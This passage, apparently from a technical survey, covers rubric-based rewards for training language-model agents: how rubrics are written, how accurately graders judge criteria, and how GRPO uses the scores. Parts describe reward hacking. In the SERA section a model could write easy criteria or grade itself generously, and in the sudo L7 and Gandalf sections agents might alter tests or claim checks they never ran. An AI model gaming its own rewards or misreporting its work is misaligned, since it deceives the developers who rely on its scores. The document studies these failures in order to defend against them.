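Mei and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 1,000 questions. With rubrics written by GPT-5, the model's score on ResearchQA, a benchmark of academic questions, rose from 69.9 to 73.7. Gemini's rubrics raised it less, to 71.7, but helped more on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, where the model scored 57.3 with Gemini's rubrics and 54.0 with GPT-5's.

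The model can also research and write the rubrics itself. After each round of training, the updated model writes the rubrics for the next round. Three rounds brought the 8-billion-parameter model to 72.4 on ResearchQA without help from a larger model. Mei and colleagues then deliberately trained a 30-billion-parameter model for more rounds. By the fourth round, its average on research tasks had fallen from 51.3 to 22.7, and in the fifth, training broke down completely. The flaws accumulated because each new set of rubrics came from a model trained on earlier, flawed rubrics.

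Before the scores collapsed, the share of rewards that were either 0 or almost 1 rose from 5% in the second round to 20% in the third. Mei and colleagues propose stopping when this share exceeds 15% or twice its previous value, whichever is higher. They saw the same pattern in a 14-billion-parameter model, but two models provide only limited evidence for a stopping rule.

### Criteria drawn from answers

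A model writing a rubric can also learn what matters by looking at answers. Li and colleagues did this for about 110,000 questions in medicine, science, writing, chat and instruction following. They gave the model a list of principles for good criteria and an existing answer to each question, so that the criteria would fit real answers. Several models wrote rubrics separately, and a model then merged them and removed duplicates. This step should make the rubric less likely to require one answer's approach when others would work as well.

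The last step makes the rubric harder. A model compares two high-scoring answers with the existing criteria and looks for what makes an answer exceptional. A criterion asking whether code is correct might lead to another asking whether it handles a rare case efficiently. Without these harder criteria, a strong policy would soon meet every criterion on every attempt, and the reward could no longer separate its better attempts from its worse ones.

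Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base with rubrics from each stage of this process. Before this training, the model scored 22.8 on HealthBench, a medical benchmark with physician-written criteria. Training with the simplest rubrics GPT-5.1 wrote raised the score to 60.9. Adding answers and principles raised it to 63.8, merging several models' rubrics raised it to 65.0, and adding the harder criteria raised it to 66.2. As in the DeepRubric experiment, the simplest rubrics produced most of the gain, though a base model is easy to improve because it has not yet learned to follow instructions.

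*OpenRubrics*, by Liu, Xu and colleagues, uses pairs of answers in which one is known to be better. In one example, the task is to negate the sentence "I was delighted to hear from you". The preferred answer is "I was not delighted to hear from you" and the rejected one is "I did not hear from you". By comparing them, a model can work out that the new sentence should keep the structure of the original, a criterion the prompt leaves unstated.

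Because the preferred answer is already known, Liu and colleagues can also filter the rubrics. The model judges each pair again using the rubric, and they discard the rubric if the model picks the wrong answer. This filter tests the rubric as a whole, so a useless criterion can remain alongside a good one. An 8-billion-parameter grading model trained on the remaining rubrics averaged 70.1 on answer-comparison benchmarks, while the best earlier model of similar size averaged 61.7. But the method needs preference labels, and some of these came from existing datasets of human judgments, so it is only partly free of human annotation. The other labels came from reward models or checking programs.

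### Leaving to programs what they can check

In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, one model writes a weighted rubric from each prompt. Another extracts the prompt's hard constraints, such as lengths, counts, and required or forbidden words, and writes small programs to check them. These programs are ready before training starts, and every attempt at the same prompt is graded with the same rubric and programs.

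The reward combines three scores between 0 and 1:

$$
R = \frac{s_r + s_c + \alpha s_g}{2+\alpha}
$$

Here $s_r$ is the rubric score, with half credit for partly met criteria, $s_c is the share of programs that the answer passes, and $s_g$ is the grader's overall mark, whose weight is set by $\alpha$. If the prompt has no hard constraints, $s_c$ is omitted and the divisor becomes $1+\alpha$.

On RewardBench v2, the rubric alone scored 77.0, the overall mark alone 80.0, and the two together 84.7. This is apparently because a list of separate criteria misses qualities that a reader notices in the whole answer, while the overall mark misses specific requirements. Adding the programs raised the combined score only to 85.1, but it raised the score on questions about following precise instructions from 68.3 to 71.0. In a training experiment with a 7-billion-parameter model, the programs raised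 the average score on three benchmarks from 47.8 to 49.9.

*Reward Engine* (2026) applies a similar idea to agents that use tools. Under its instructions, a model must link each criterion to a calculation, test run or source lookup where one is suitable, and keep requirements it can't measure visible in the rubric. Without the second instruction, the model could write a rubric that covers only what is easy to check.

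### Training the rubric writer

In all these systems, developers have no guarantee that a model's criteria track success. Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents*, train a model to write criteria that do. In their system, SERA, a parent agent splits a task into subtasks and delegates them to copies of itself, called children. Before a child starts, the parent writes a short weighted rubric for the child's subtask. After the child finishes, the same model grades the work against the rubric, and the score becomes the child's reward.

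The same model therefore writes the criteria, does the work and grades it, which gives it an obvious way to cheat. Suppose the subtask is to craft a wooden pickaxe in a game, and the only criterion is that the child agent reports having finished. Every child can meet that criterion, whether or not it made the pickaxe. If training rewarded the model for high rubric scores in general, it could raise its reward by writing easier criteria or grading more generously, without getting better at crafting.

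Lyu and colleagues counter this in several ways. They freeze the rubric before the child starts, so the parent can't fit the criteria to what the child did. When the rubric score serves as a reward, the training update covers only the child's own work and leaves out the text of the rubric and of the verdict. Rubric writing has a separate reward, based on outcomes that the model doesn't decide. The software copies the state of the environment at the moment of delegation, runs several attempts at the same subtask, and has a program or an outside language model establish which of them succeeded. The rubric then has to put the successes above the failures. For each pair of attempts with different outcomes, the penalty is

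$$
\max\bigl(0,\ \delta - (s_{\text{better}} - s_{\text{worse}})\bigr),
$$

where $s_{\text{better}}$ is the rubric score of the attempt with the better outcome, $s_{\text{worse}}$ is the score of the other attempt, and $\delta$ is the required margin. The training software averages this penalty over all such pairs.

The penalty removes the incentive to write easy criteria. With a margin of 0.2, a criterion that only checks whether the child reports having finished is penalized by 0.2, because a success and a failure both score 1. There is no penalty for a criterion that checks for the pickaxe in the inventory, since the success scores 1 and the failure scores 0.

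However, the penalty depends only on the order of the scores and the gap between them. A rubric that gives the success 1 and the failure 0.8 also has no penalty, and 0.8 may still be high enough to reinforce the failed attempt, because training compares a child's score with the average result of other attempts at the whole task. As a safeguard, a child that did not complete its subtask gets a score of zero, but the model itself judges whether it did. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that scores could still drift from real success.

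The SERA paper tests its method with a 4-billion-parameter model in two simulated text environments. The baseline is an earlier method in which a program or an outside model marks each subtask as pass or fail. In TextWorld-Sync, where several agents have to coordinate, the baseline completed 51.9% of tasks, compared with 51.1% using rubrics from an untrained writer and 60.3% using rubrics from a trained one. Adding a reward for splitting up the task well raised the result to 65.1%. In the crafting game TextCraft-Synth, the baseline completed 68.9% of tasks, compared with 72.3% using the untrained writer's rubrics and 74.8% using the trained writer's.

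Lyu and colleagues also tried adding a reward for rubrics that gave different attempts widely spread scores, and success in the crafting game fell from 74.8% to 65.8%. A rubric can separate attempts clearly but rank them in the wrong order, so a wide spread of scores is not evidence of a good rubric. Harder criteria therefore call for some caution, because developers add them to separate good answers from one another.

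SERA needs outcomes that something outside the model can check, at least for part of the training. A program checks the outcome in the crafting game, but no such check exists for the laptop recommendation, so the rubric writer would have to learn from another language model's verdicts.

### Common defects

DeepRubric's check gives the most detailed figures on what goes wrong. In 56.4% of the revised examples, the main problem was a mismatch between question and rubric, such as a criterion covering something outside the question. In 18.2% it was weak support in the documents, and in 8.3% it was a question that was too broad or that merged its parts badly. Another 8.2% had criteria with negative weights, which GPT-5.1 removed. The writing model had been instructed to include such criteria but also to keep weights between 0 and 1. Poorly designed criteria, such as ones that combined several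 requirements, were the main problem in only 5.3%.

These figures depend heavily on who is checking and how strictly. GPT-5.1 found something to change in over 90% of DeepRubric's examples, whereas people judged 48 of the 50 rubric trees they examined from *CAP* faithful to their tasks. Many of the changes to DeepRubric's examples were probably minor, since training without any revision lowered its score by only 1.5 points. Each example also counts only under its main reason for revision, so the figures may undercount less serious defects.

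Mei and colleagues print examples of the defects in rubrics that the model in training wrote itself, for the question of whether playing on artificial turf with plastic microbeads can cause permanent lung damage. One criterion from the first round refers to something "as stated in the report", though the question mentions no report. A grader who can't see that document can't fully test the criterion.

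A criterion from the second round combines several requirements and is too specific. It requires findings from three US agencies and the yearly decline in lung function in two groups of people, with one figure given to a thousandth of a litre. An excellent answer could leave all of this out, and it is unclear how to grade an answer that includes only half.

Mei and colleagues call the second-round rubrics more "verifiable" based on how many contain a comparison sign followed by a number. A number makes a criterion easier to check, but it may still be wrong or irrelevant. The share of rubrics with such a comparison rose from 3.8% to 41.7%, while the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of expert knowledge, fell from 77.5 to 74.3. They attribute the fall to criteria that had become too specific.

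Vague and redundant criteria also distort the reward. Almost any fluent text can pass a criterion that asks only for a "clear" answer. If two criteria ask for the same thing in different words, a flat average counts it twice. Longer rubrics leave more room for repetition, but they can cover more of the task. When Mei and colleagues varied the length, rubrics with 40 to 50 criteria gave the best results on research tasks (50.6, compared with 48.7 for five to eight criteria). The shortest rubrics gave the best results on tests of expert knowledge (72.8, compared with 69.0 for the longest).

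### Comparisons with expert rubrics

It is hard to tell from some comparisons whether generated rubrics are as good as those written by experts. Mei and colleagues trained one model on rubrics from four existing datasets, which they describe as expert-authored, and others on rubrics written by GPT-5 and Gemini. The model trained on the existing rubrics scored 73.2 on ResearchQA and 71.5 on MMLU-Pro, while the one trained on GPT-5's rubrics scored 73.7 and 74.8. But two of the four datasets come from Gunjal and colleagues, who had language models derive the criteria from reference answers, and a third drew its criteria from academic survey articles. Only HealthBench's rubrics clearly came from experts writing criteria for each question, so the experiment largely compares newer generated rubrics with older ones.

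Li and colleagues compared two sets of generated rubrics by creating new ones for the medical questions in the dataset by Gunjal and colleagues. The model scored 47.7 on HealthBench when trained with the old rubrics and 62.1 when trained with the new ones. Newer models wrote the new rubrics, so the improvement may come as much from those models as from the method. Still, physicians wrote the HealthBench criteria, so the result is fairly good evidence that a model can learn much of what experts look for from generated rubrics. It doesn't show how well the same model would have done if physicians had also written the training rubrics.

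*RubricRAG* (2026) instead compares generated rubrics directly with reference rubrics, including those from HealthBench and those for the 101 questions in the ResearchRubrics benchmark. It also found that human-written rubrics were better at identifying the stronger of two answers when they were written for the specific question than when they were more general. A rubric written by an expert is therefore not necessarily a demanding standard for generated ones, because a general checklist can miss the same details as a model's guess.

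## How accurately graders judge single criteria

Even a well-written criterion gives a useful reward only if the grader can tell whether the work meets it. That depends partly on what the grader can see. Suppose an agent has to prepare a budget workbook and email it to a manager, and the rubric has four criteria:

1. The workbook has a sheet named "Summary".
2. The email explains why the project is over budget.
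3. The agent looked up the current exchange rate before converting any costs.
4. The total updates when someone changes a cost.

A short program can check the finished workbook for the sheet name. The second criterion needs a language model, but the model only has to read the email. The third concerns what the agent did, so the grader has to read the trajectory, the full record of the agent's messages, tool calls and their results. The trajectory may not be enough for the fourth, because a formula and a typed-in number can look the same when a workbook is converted to plain text. The surest check is to open the file, change a cost and see whether the results update, which requires a grader that is itself an agent.

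Programs are consistent, but they check only what their authors anticipated. *ShellBench* (2026), a benchmark of everyday tasks for agents, uses a language model to grade 90 of its 100 tasks because automatic text matching is often too rigid for free-form answers. Programs can also accept bad work. In *Back to Basics* (2026), a study of web agents, a person reviewed 24 attempts that the checking programs had accepted and a language model had rejected, and found that the programs were right about 19 of them. When the two graders disagreed, though, it was usually the model that accepted the attempt (201 of 253 cases).

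A language model that reads only the final output can't check claims about how the agent produced it. For example, an email can state that the agent confirmed the exchange rate even if it didn't. The trajectory would show whether the agent checked the rate, but the grader would have to find a few relevant lines in a very long record.

*sudo L7* (Heiner, Niebres and colleagues, 2026) uses a grading agent for software engineering. The grader reads the transcript, runs the code and, for some tasks, opens the finished application in a browser. Automatic test results count as evidence but do not set the score, and the grader can see whether the agent being graded altered the tests. An attempt with working code can still fail if the agent claims in its final report to have run a check that it never ran.

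### Judging from text

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, measured how well language models judge criteria by reading. Their benchmark, RuVerBench, has 2,458 pairs of an output and a criterion, each with a human label of met or unmet. In 1,615 pairs the output is a research report, averaging 7,100 tokens (a token is a fragment of text, often a short word). In the other 843 it is a coding agent's trajectory, averaging 49,400 tokens. For the reports, the grader sees only the question and the report, not the sources. It can therefore judge whether the report contains what the criterion requires, but not whether a cited source supports a claim.

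Plain accuracy would be misleading here, because 698 of the 843 coding criteria are met. A grader that always answered "met" would be right 83% of the time. Peng and colleagues use balanced accuracy instead, which gives met and unmet criteria equal weight:

$$
\text{balanced accuracy}=\frac12\left(\frac{\text{met criteria marked met}}{\text{all met criteria}}+\frac{\text{unmet criteria marked unmet}}{\text{all unmet criteria}}\right)
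$$

A grader that always answers "met" gets every met criterion right and every unmet one wrong, so it scores 50%, the same as guessing. Peng and colleagues calculate this score separately for four categories of criteria in each domain and then average the results.

| Grader | Research reports | Coding trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1 Pro Preview | 94.7 | 86.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4 | 89.4 |
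| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 89.3 | 70.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 51.6 | 61.7 |
| People, average of two groups | 94.5 | 90.5 |

The best model in each domain scores about the same as the human average. On coding, however, that average combines two groups with very different scores. The hired annotators scored 94.8, over five points above the best model, and an internal group scored 86.2. The comparison also favours people, because the final labels come from the same two groups, with a further review wherever they disagreed.

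Zhu and colleagues used Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, one of the weaker models, to grade reports when they trained their research agent. It is only about five points behind the best model on reports, which makes it a reasonable choice for that job. But it is almost 19 points behind on coding trajectories, so a developer who chose it to grade those because of its score on reports would get a much worse grader than expected. On reports, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is barely better than guessing.

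Accuracy also depends on the kind of criterion. In research reports, models did best on format and worse on facts and reasoning. GPT-5.4 scored 95.1 on format and 86.4 on logic. In coding, the hardest categories were tool use and compliance with standing rules, such as a project's instructions on style or safety. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 86.0 on whether the agent did the requested task but 72.1 on whether it used its tools properly. A grader can often judge the task from the end of the trajectory, but a rule about tools may apply to every call in it. The figures for single coding categories are rough. If unmet criteria are spread evenly, the tools category has only about 16, and one wrong verdict on any of them lowers the grader's score in that category by three points.

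### How the models go wrong

Peng and colleagues read the stronger models' wrong verdicts and found two common patterns. In one, the grader passes a response that meets only part of a requirement. A criterion in the research set required a table row to include a study's title, a statistical test and a measure of industry diversification. Qwen3.5-27B passed a row that gave the market, the period and the main conclusion instead. Another criterion, for a coding agent, prohibited revealing hidden instructions. The agent refused to print a secret key but explained that a hidden rule prevented it, and the grader credited the refusal.

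In the other pattern, graders add requirements to the criterion. Claude Opus 4.7 failed an answer that described a filter for copied code because the answer did not explicitly call the filter a necessary safeguard, although the criterion did not require this. In a variant, a model applies a standard of good behaviour that differs from the criterion. One rule required the agent to write to the user in Chinese, but because the user had written in English, DeepSeek V4 Pro passed an agent that wrote in English.

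These mistakes differ from model to model. When Peng and colleagues compared the criteria that Gemini-3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 got wrong, the overlap averaged only 16% for research and 21% for coding. A vote among different models might therefore correct many individual errors, although this experiment did not test voting. A model's strictness can also vary by task. GPT-5.4 tended to add requirements in coding but to accept near-matches in research reports.

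RuVerBench probably makes grading look easier than it usually is. Its criteria come from rubrics that people wrote or validated, and Peng and colleagues then removed criteria that were subjective, combined several conditions or depended on missing information. For example, they removed a demand for the "most up-to-date" information from a task that set no date. About 6% of the original criteria were ambiguous or impossible to verify. Generated rubrics can contain many more such criteria. In experiments by Mei and colleagues, a model wrote itself a criterion that included findings from three agencies and several exact figures, and it would not have passed this filter.

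### Prompts, batches and votes

Peng and colleagues tested whether three changes in how developers use a model would improve its verdicts. They tested six models on a fifth of the benchmark.

The first was the wording of the instructions. A strict prompt told the grader to pass a criterion only if the output met it explicitly and completely. On coding, this raised the balanced accuracy of Qwen3.5-27B by 11.8 points and lowered that of Kimi K2.6 by 9.2. A flexible prompt, which told the grader to accept equivalent wording, lowered the coding scores of five of the six models. Peng and colleagues conclude that weaker models are more sensitive to the prompt. The evidence for this is weak, because Kimi K2.6 was the strongest of the six and its score still changed by 9.2 points. The smaller sample also means that a few verdicts can change the scores a lot. If the unmet criteria were spread evenly,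 the tools category would have about four of them, and a single verdict could change the overall coding score by three points.

The second change was to put several criteria into one call, so that the model reads the output once instead of once per criterion. For research reports, this saved money, and accuracy fell by small, uneven amounts. For coding trajectories, the losses were too large to be noise. Kimi K2.6 lost 20 points with two criteria per call, and GLM-5.1 lost 35 with five.

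The third was to ask the same model several times and take the majority verdict. If a model gives the right verdict on a criterion with probability $p$, and its answers are independent, a majority of three is right with probability

$$
p^3+3p^2(1-p).
$$

If a grader judges a criterion correctly with probability $p=0.8$, the majority of three independent votes is correct with probability about 0.90, so voting helps. If $p=0.3$, that probability falls to about 0.22, so voting makes a wrong verdict more likely. The results fit this formula. On coding, five votes raised DeepSeek V4 Flash by 4.3 points and Kimi K2.6 by 3.0, and further votes added almost nothing. Gains on research reports were about one point at most. GPT-OSS-120B got worse with more votes and was down 3.6 points after nine. It gave the wrong verdict in most of its nine runs on about a fifth of the coding criteria, and more votes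 can't correct errors that consistent.

### Letting the grader open the files

RuVerBench covers graders that read text, but much professional work consists of spreadsheets, slides and documents. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (Dücker, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) introduces BankerVerifierBench, a test of graders on this kind of work. It uses 24 tasks from BankerToolBench, with one rollout each and 2,464 criteria in total. Two practising investment bankers independently judged every criterion, and a senior reviewer settled disagreements and made corrections.

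The bankers agreed on 92.1% of the criteria. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, since about two-thirds of the criteria are met. Two people who marked criteria "met" at that rate without looking at the work would agree about 55% of the time. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining distance to full agreement people cover:

$$
\kappa=\frac{0.921-0.553}{1-0.553}\approx 0.82
$$

A value of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement.

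Because of the same imbalance, a grader that always answered "met" would be right on 66.3% of the criteria. Dücker and colleagues therefore score graders by their F1 on unmet criteria, which is 0 for a grader that always answers "met". F1 is $2PR/(P+R)$, where precision $P$ is the share of the grader's "unmet" verdicts that are correct and recall $R$ is the share of unmet criteria that it finds.

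Dücker and colleagues also built their own grader, Gandalf. They had a language model analyse what a grader must be able to do to check each criterion in the banking rubrics, and grouped the answers into nine abilities, such as recalculating a figure or tracing a value from one sheet to another. From these they derived three design principles:

- The grader should be an agent that decides for each criterion which files to open and which checks to run, instead of following fixed steps.
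- It should work in the same environment as the agent it grades, with the same files, software and tools. It can then inspect formulas and layout that conversion to text would destroy.
- It should accept written guidance about the field, such as which figures bankers show as negative, separately from the criteria.

The second principle creates a risk, because a grader with full access could change the work before judging it. Gandalf therefore has read-only access to the original work and data. It starts after the rollout has finished, runs under a separate user account and works on a temporary copy of the files, where it can run calculations.

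Dücker and colleagues compared Gandalf with three existing graders, all using the language model Gemini 3 Flash. They used the banking tasks and a second set of 24 tasks from OpenClaw, an environment for personal errands such as booking appointments and messaging contacts.

| Grader | What it works from | Wrong verdicts, banking | Wrong verdicts, errands | Cost of grading the 24 banking tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
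| AutoRubric | The trajectory | 11.1% | 7.6% | $80.92 |
| Archipelago | Text extracted from changed files | 10.3% | 21.8% | $46.73 |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | Files opened in a planned series of steps | 18.5% | 19.8% | $53.25 |
| Gandalf | Files and tools, in whatever order it chooses | 9.2% | 5.3% | $9.81 |

On the banking tasks, Gandalf's F1 was 0.864 and Archipelago's 0.852, a difference within the noise, but Gandalf's grading cost only about a fifth as much. Archipelago makes a separate call for every criterion, whereas Gandalf grades about half a rubric in one session and can reuse what it has already opened. Grading cost matters because training requires grading a great many rollouts. Archipelago's grading of the 24 banking rollouts cost more than three times the $14.36 spent generating them.

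Graders with more access were not always more accurate. Agent-as-a-Judge can open the files, but it made many more mistakes on the banking tasks than AutoRubric, which never sees them. The trajectory often records what the agent wrote into a file, and many banking criteria state the expected figure, so a grader can often check them by reading the trajectory. On the errands, Archipelago's errors more than doubled. Dücker and colleagues suggest that a snapshot of the environment is a poor record of what the agent's tools did, such as whether they sent a message. AutoRubric did well there, probably because the trajectory contains the call that sent the message.

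Gandalf also graded criteria in large groups without the losses that Peng and colleagues observed. Its F1 was 0.858 with 64 criteria per session, 0.880 with 16 and 0.870 with 4, and the groups of 4 cost nearly three times as much as the groups of 16. This is probably because an agent can return to the files for each criterion, while the models in RuVerBench had to answer every question from a single long text. Some criteria were difficult for every grader. Gandalf was wrong on 4.8% of criteria about single data points, but on about 16% of those about visual presentation and 15% of those that required tracing a value between files.

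### How far the Gandalf results go

The experiments support some of the three principles more than others. Dücker and colleagues switched the written guidance and the environment's special data tools on and off. Neither measurably changed F1, though the guidance made Gandalf a little stricter. The data tools may have been redundant, because the agent had often saved the data it retrieved in files that Gandalf could open. Gandalf kept its basic access to the files throughout these tests, so they don't show whether that access matters.

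RewardKit, a grader that another team developed at about the same time, provides better evidence for the general approach. Like Gandalf, it is an agent that works inside the environment and chooses its own checks. With GPT-5.4-Mini as the underlying model, RewardKit reached an F1 of 0.884 on the banking tasks and Gandalf reached 0.883, and RewardKit cost less. The similar scores suggest that Gandalf's particular design adds little to the shared approach.

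The company Handshake AI made both Gandalf and BankerVerifierBench, and Gandalf's design principles came from an earlier version of the same rubrics. That favours Gandalf over graders built for other tasks. On the errands, a different setting, Gandalf again had the highest F1, at 0.955. AutoRubric was second at 0.934 and cost less than a fifth as much. But Handshake AI collected that dataset too and has not released it, so nobody else can repeat the test. Each set contains only 24 tasks, and Dücker and colleagues did not train an agent with any of these graders.

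### Similar scores, opposite mistakes

F1 gives equal weight to false positives and false negatives, but they can affect training differently. When a grader wrongly marks a criterion as met, training reinforces work that fails it. A false negative withholds credit from good work, which can slow learning but does not reward a fault.

Two versions of Gandalf have F1 scores too close to separate, 0.864 with Gemini 3 Flash and 0.849 with GPT-6.1 Sol, but their errors differ. With Gemini 3 Flash, it wrongly accepted about 115 of the 831 unmet banking criteria and wrongly rejected about 111 of the 1,633 met ones. With GPT-6.1 Sol, it wrongly accepted only about 22 and wrongly rejected about 266. If the main worry is that a policy will learn to exploit leniency, the GPT-6.1 Sol version looks like the safer training grader, at least for rollouts like these.

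GPT-6.1 Sol may not be as strict on other tasks as it was in the banking test. It is also the grader in ShellBench, where annotators judged a sample of the same criteria without seeing its verdicts. When the annotators reached a consensus, the grader agreed with them on 89.9% of criteria. It accepted 12 of the 76 criteria they judged unmet (16%), compared with about 3% in the banking test, and rejected 16 of the 202 they judged met (8%). The sampling took the grader's verdicts into account, which affects these rates, but the contrast is large enough that developers should measure leniency separately for each task and set of instructions.

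### Testing graders with damaged work

Comparing verdicts on ordinary outputs may reveal little about rare but serious errors. *Who Grades the Graders?* (Shi, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a post from the data company Scale AI, tested graders for computer-use agents, which operate office software to produce documents such as spreadsheets and financial memos. Coding models wrote 603 checking programs, all of which gave full marks to the reference answers. Shi and colleagues then deliberately corrupted the most important number in each finished document from 38 tasks.

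None of the 38 programs failed the corrupted document. In 25 cases the score stayed at 1.0 because the program didn't detect the error. The other 13 programs marked the relevant item as wrong, but their overall scores fell by only 0.4% to 10.7% because a weighted average made a fatal error look minor. Making the main figure a critical node would help those 13, whereas more accurate verdicts would not. Shi and colleagues recommend such nodes for core facts, together with a corruption test for every new program.

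A language model that graded the same kind of work had different weaknesses. Given three identical copies of one output, it returned scores of 0, 0.125 and 0.175. It also gave a perfect financial memo only 0.5. The software that prepared the memo for grading had extracted the text and tables but left out the charts. The model marked the chart criteria as met, even though it wrote that it could not verify them. Once the software also processed the images, the perfect memo scored 0.98, and the model caught an error in another memo, where a chart showed a loss as a gain. Unlike the models that misread a requirement, this one lacked the evidence, so a better model would not have solved the problem.

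The findings about the language model are single cases, so they show that such failures happen but not how often. The tasks and programs are also Scale AI's own. Shi and colleagues report that their programs agreed with the language model on 99.5% of items, but this covers only items the model had passed, so it doesn't show whether the programs catch the faults the model finds.

### What expert disagreement implies

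All these accuracy figures treat human labels as correct, but people sometimes label the same criterion differently. The two bankers in BankerVerifierBench differed on 7.9% of criteria. In RuVerBench, the two groups of annotators differed on 9.6%, even though Peng and colleagues had removed the ambiguous criteria. In the study behind sudo L7, two software engineers differed on about 15% of 293 verdicts. They had seen the verdict of three language models wherever all three agreed, which probably made the engineers agree more often. Each model agreed with the first engineer on 85% or 86% of verdicts, about as often as the second engineer did.

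Suppose that a grader matches the bankers on every criterion where they agreed, and that the senior reviewer left those labels unchanged. Those criteria alone bring its accuracy to 92.1%. If it also matches the senior reviewer on half of the disputed criteria, its accuracy is 96%, and if it matches on all of them, 100%. The last four points depend entirely on how often it agrees with one reviewer about criteria on which two practising bankers disagreed. With different reviewers, a different grader might score highest.

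Some disagreements are slips that a careful review can correct, which is how *Mind2Web 2* arrived at its 99%. Others reflect a real difference of opinion, and a final label of "met" or "unmet" doesn't show which kind of disagreement came before it. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark of how agents learn from experience, reports that its grading agent matched human labels on 96.9% of 732 rubric items. The annotators had first resolved their own disagreements, so this figure measures agreement with their final answers. The agent ran on DeepSeek V4 Flash, which reached a balanced accuracy of only 81.3 on RuVerBench's coding trajectories. The two measures differ, but a gap that large suggests that the criteria and the grader's access to evidence matter as much as the model.

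Labels from language models can be wrong too. *RubricEval* (2026), an earlier test of how accurately graders judge whether answers follow instructions, uses model-generated labels for 3,486 criteria. People agreed with 85% of the labels in a sample of 160. A perfect grader might therefore score only about 85% on that test, and a grader that repeated the errors in the labels could score higher.

Clearer criteria should reduce disagreement, but a language model can't be relied on to clarify them alone. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), a model clarified grading guidelines without seeing any human labels. The five grader models then agreed with one another more often, but they didn't agree more often with people. This is also a reason to be cautious about reference panels of strong models, whose consensus may partly reflect a shared reading of the rubric.

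A grader that agrees well with experts on single criteria may still rank attempts differently from them. In the sudo L7 study, the engineers also chose the better of two attempts at the same task. Gemini 4 Argon agreed with the first engineer's choice on 14 of 15 pairs and GPT-6 Astra on 9, although their agreement on single criteria was almost identical. Fifteen pairs are too few to rank the two models. But a reward depends on comparisons like these, so developers need to test them directly, particularly where experts disagree too much for small differences in criterion accuracy to be meaningful.

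## How rubric scores train an agent

The usual training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the policy attempt one task several times and reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average. A grading error therefore harms training by changing how one attempt's score compares with the others.

### One training step

A single step of GRPO with a rubric goes as follows:

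1. The policy attempts the task several times from the same starting point. The experiments below use between 6 and 16 rollouts per task.
2. The grader marks every criterion for every rollout.
3. The training software combines the verdicts into one reward per rollout. With a weighted average, the reward of rollout $i$ is

$$
R_i=\frac{\sum_j w_j c_{ij}}{\sum_j w_j},
$$

where $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $c_{ij}$ is 1 if the rollout meets it and 0 if not.

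4. The software compares each reward with the rest of the group. The result is the rollout's advantage,

$$
A_i=\frac{R_i-\operatorname{mean}(R)}{\operatorname{std}(R)}.
$$

5. The software updates the policy. A positive advantage makes every token the policy wrote in that rollout more probable, and a negative one makes every token less probable. The text that tools returned is left out, since the policy didn't write it. A limit on the update keeps any token's probability from moving too far at once.

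Suppose the policy writes four replies to the laptop request, and a perfect grader would score them 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.8. The mean is 0.45 and the standard deviation is about 0.22. Reply A, which scores 0.2, names three laptops but meets no other criterion. Now suppose the grader can't open A's links but accepts its prices and specifications anyway. A wrongly passes two more criteria, and its score rises to 0.6.

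| Reply | Correct score | Advantage | Score with the error | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | −1.15 | 0.6 | +0.30 |
| B | 0.4 | −0.23 | 0.4 | −0.90 |
| C | 0.4 | −0.23 | 0.4 | −0.90 |
| D | 0.8 | +1.61 | 0.8 | +1.51 |

A is still the worst reply, but the update now makes it more likely. The error also lowers the advantages of B and C, which the grader judged correctly, because A's inflated score raises the average. If the grader had instead added 0.2 to all four scores, no advantage would have changed.

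Dividing by the standard deviation has a less obvious effect. If three replies score 0.4 and the fourth 0.8, the fourth has an advantage of 1.73. If the fourth scores 0.42, its advantage is also 1.73. So when four replies are equally good and the grader makes one small mistake, that mistake alone determines the update, and at full strength. If all four scores are equal, the group contributes no update. (Some implementations calculate the standard deviation with a slightly different formula, which shrinks every advantage in a group of four by 13% but leaves the signs and the order alone.)

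### Rubrics as Rewards

Gunjal and colleagues (ICLR 2026) used this procedure to train Qwen2.5-7B on written answers in medicine and science. Their rubrics, derived from reference answers, averaged 7.5 criteria per question. For a question about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis, the rubric lists recommending about 150 milliequivalents over the first four hours as essential and interpreting one of the laboratory values as optional.

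Each criterion belongs to one of four categories, with weights of 1.0 for essential, 0.7 for important, 0.3 for optional and 0.9 for pitfalls, which are common mistakes to avoid. In explicit aggregation, GPT-4o-mini judges each criterion separately and the software takes the weighted average. In implicit aggregation, GPT-4o-mini reads the whole rubric and gives the answer a single score from 1 to 10. The implicit version did better overall, but it doesn't show which criterion produced the score, and the grader alone determines how much a missing essential point lowers it.

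The main baseline was a mark out of ten from the same grader without a rubric. Implicit aggregation beat it by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, both in relative terms. A further experiment trained on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others:

| What the grader saw when giving its mark | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Only the question and the answer | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
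| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A human-written rubric | 34.8% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Breaking the task into criteria helped about as much as showing the grader a reference answer, and doing both helped most. The human-written rubrics were no better than generated ones, as long as the model writing them could see a good answer. This is some of the best evidence for having a model write the rubrics, though the model still relied on expert knowledge in the reference answers.

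The HealthBench figures are weakened by the use of GPT-4o-mini to grade both the training and the test. In experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, this grader's rewards rose much faster than the referees' scores, so part of the 31% may come from learning what GPT-4o-mini accepts. The baselines also trained against it, which makes the comparison less one-sided. GPQA-Diamond avoids the problem because its multiple-choice questions have right answers, and the gain there was much smaller.

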